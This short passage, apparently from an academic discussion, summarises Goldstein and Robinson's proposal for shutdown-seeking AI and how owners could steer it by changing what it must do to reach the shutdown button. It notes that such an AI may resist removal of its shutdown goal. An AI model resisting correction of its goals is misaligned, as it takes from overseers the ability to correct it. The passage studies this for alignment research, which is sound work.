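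Goldstein and Robinson accept that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it is not fully corrigible. But its owner could give it different work without changing that goal, by changing what it has to do to reach the shutdown button. If the AI expects to have to do unfamiliar jobs before it can shut down, it has a reason to keep its planner until then.
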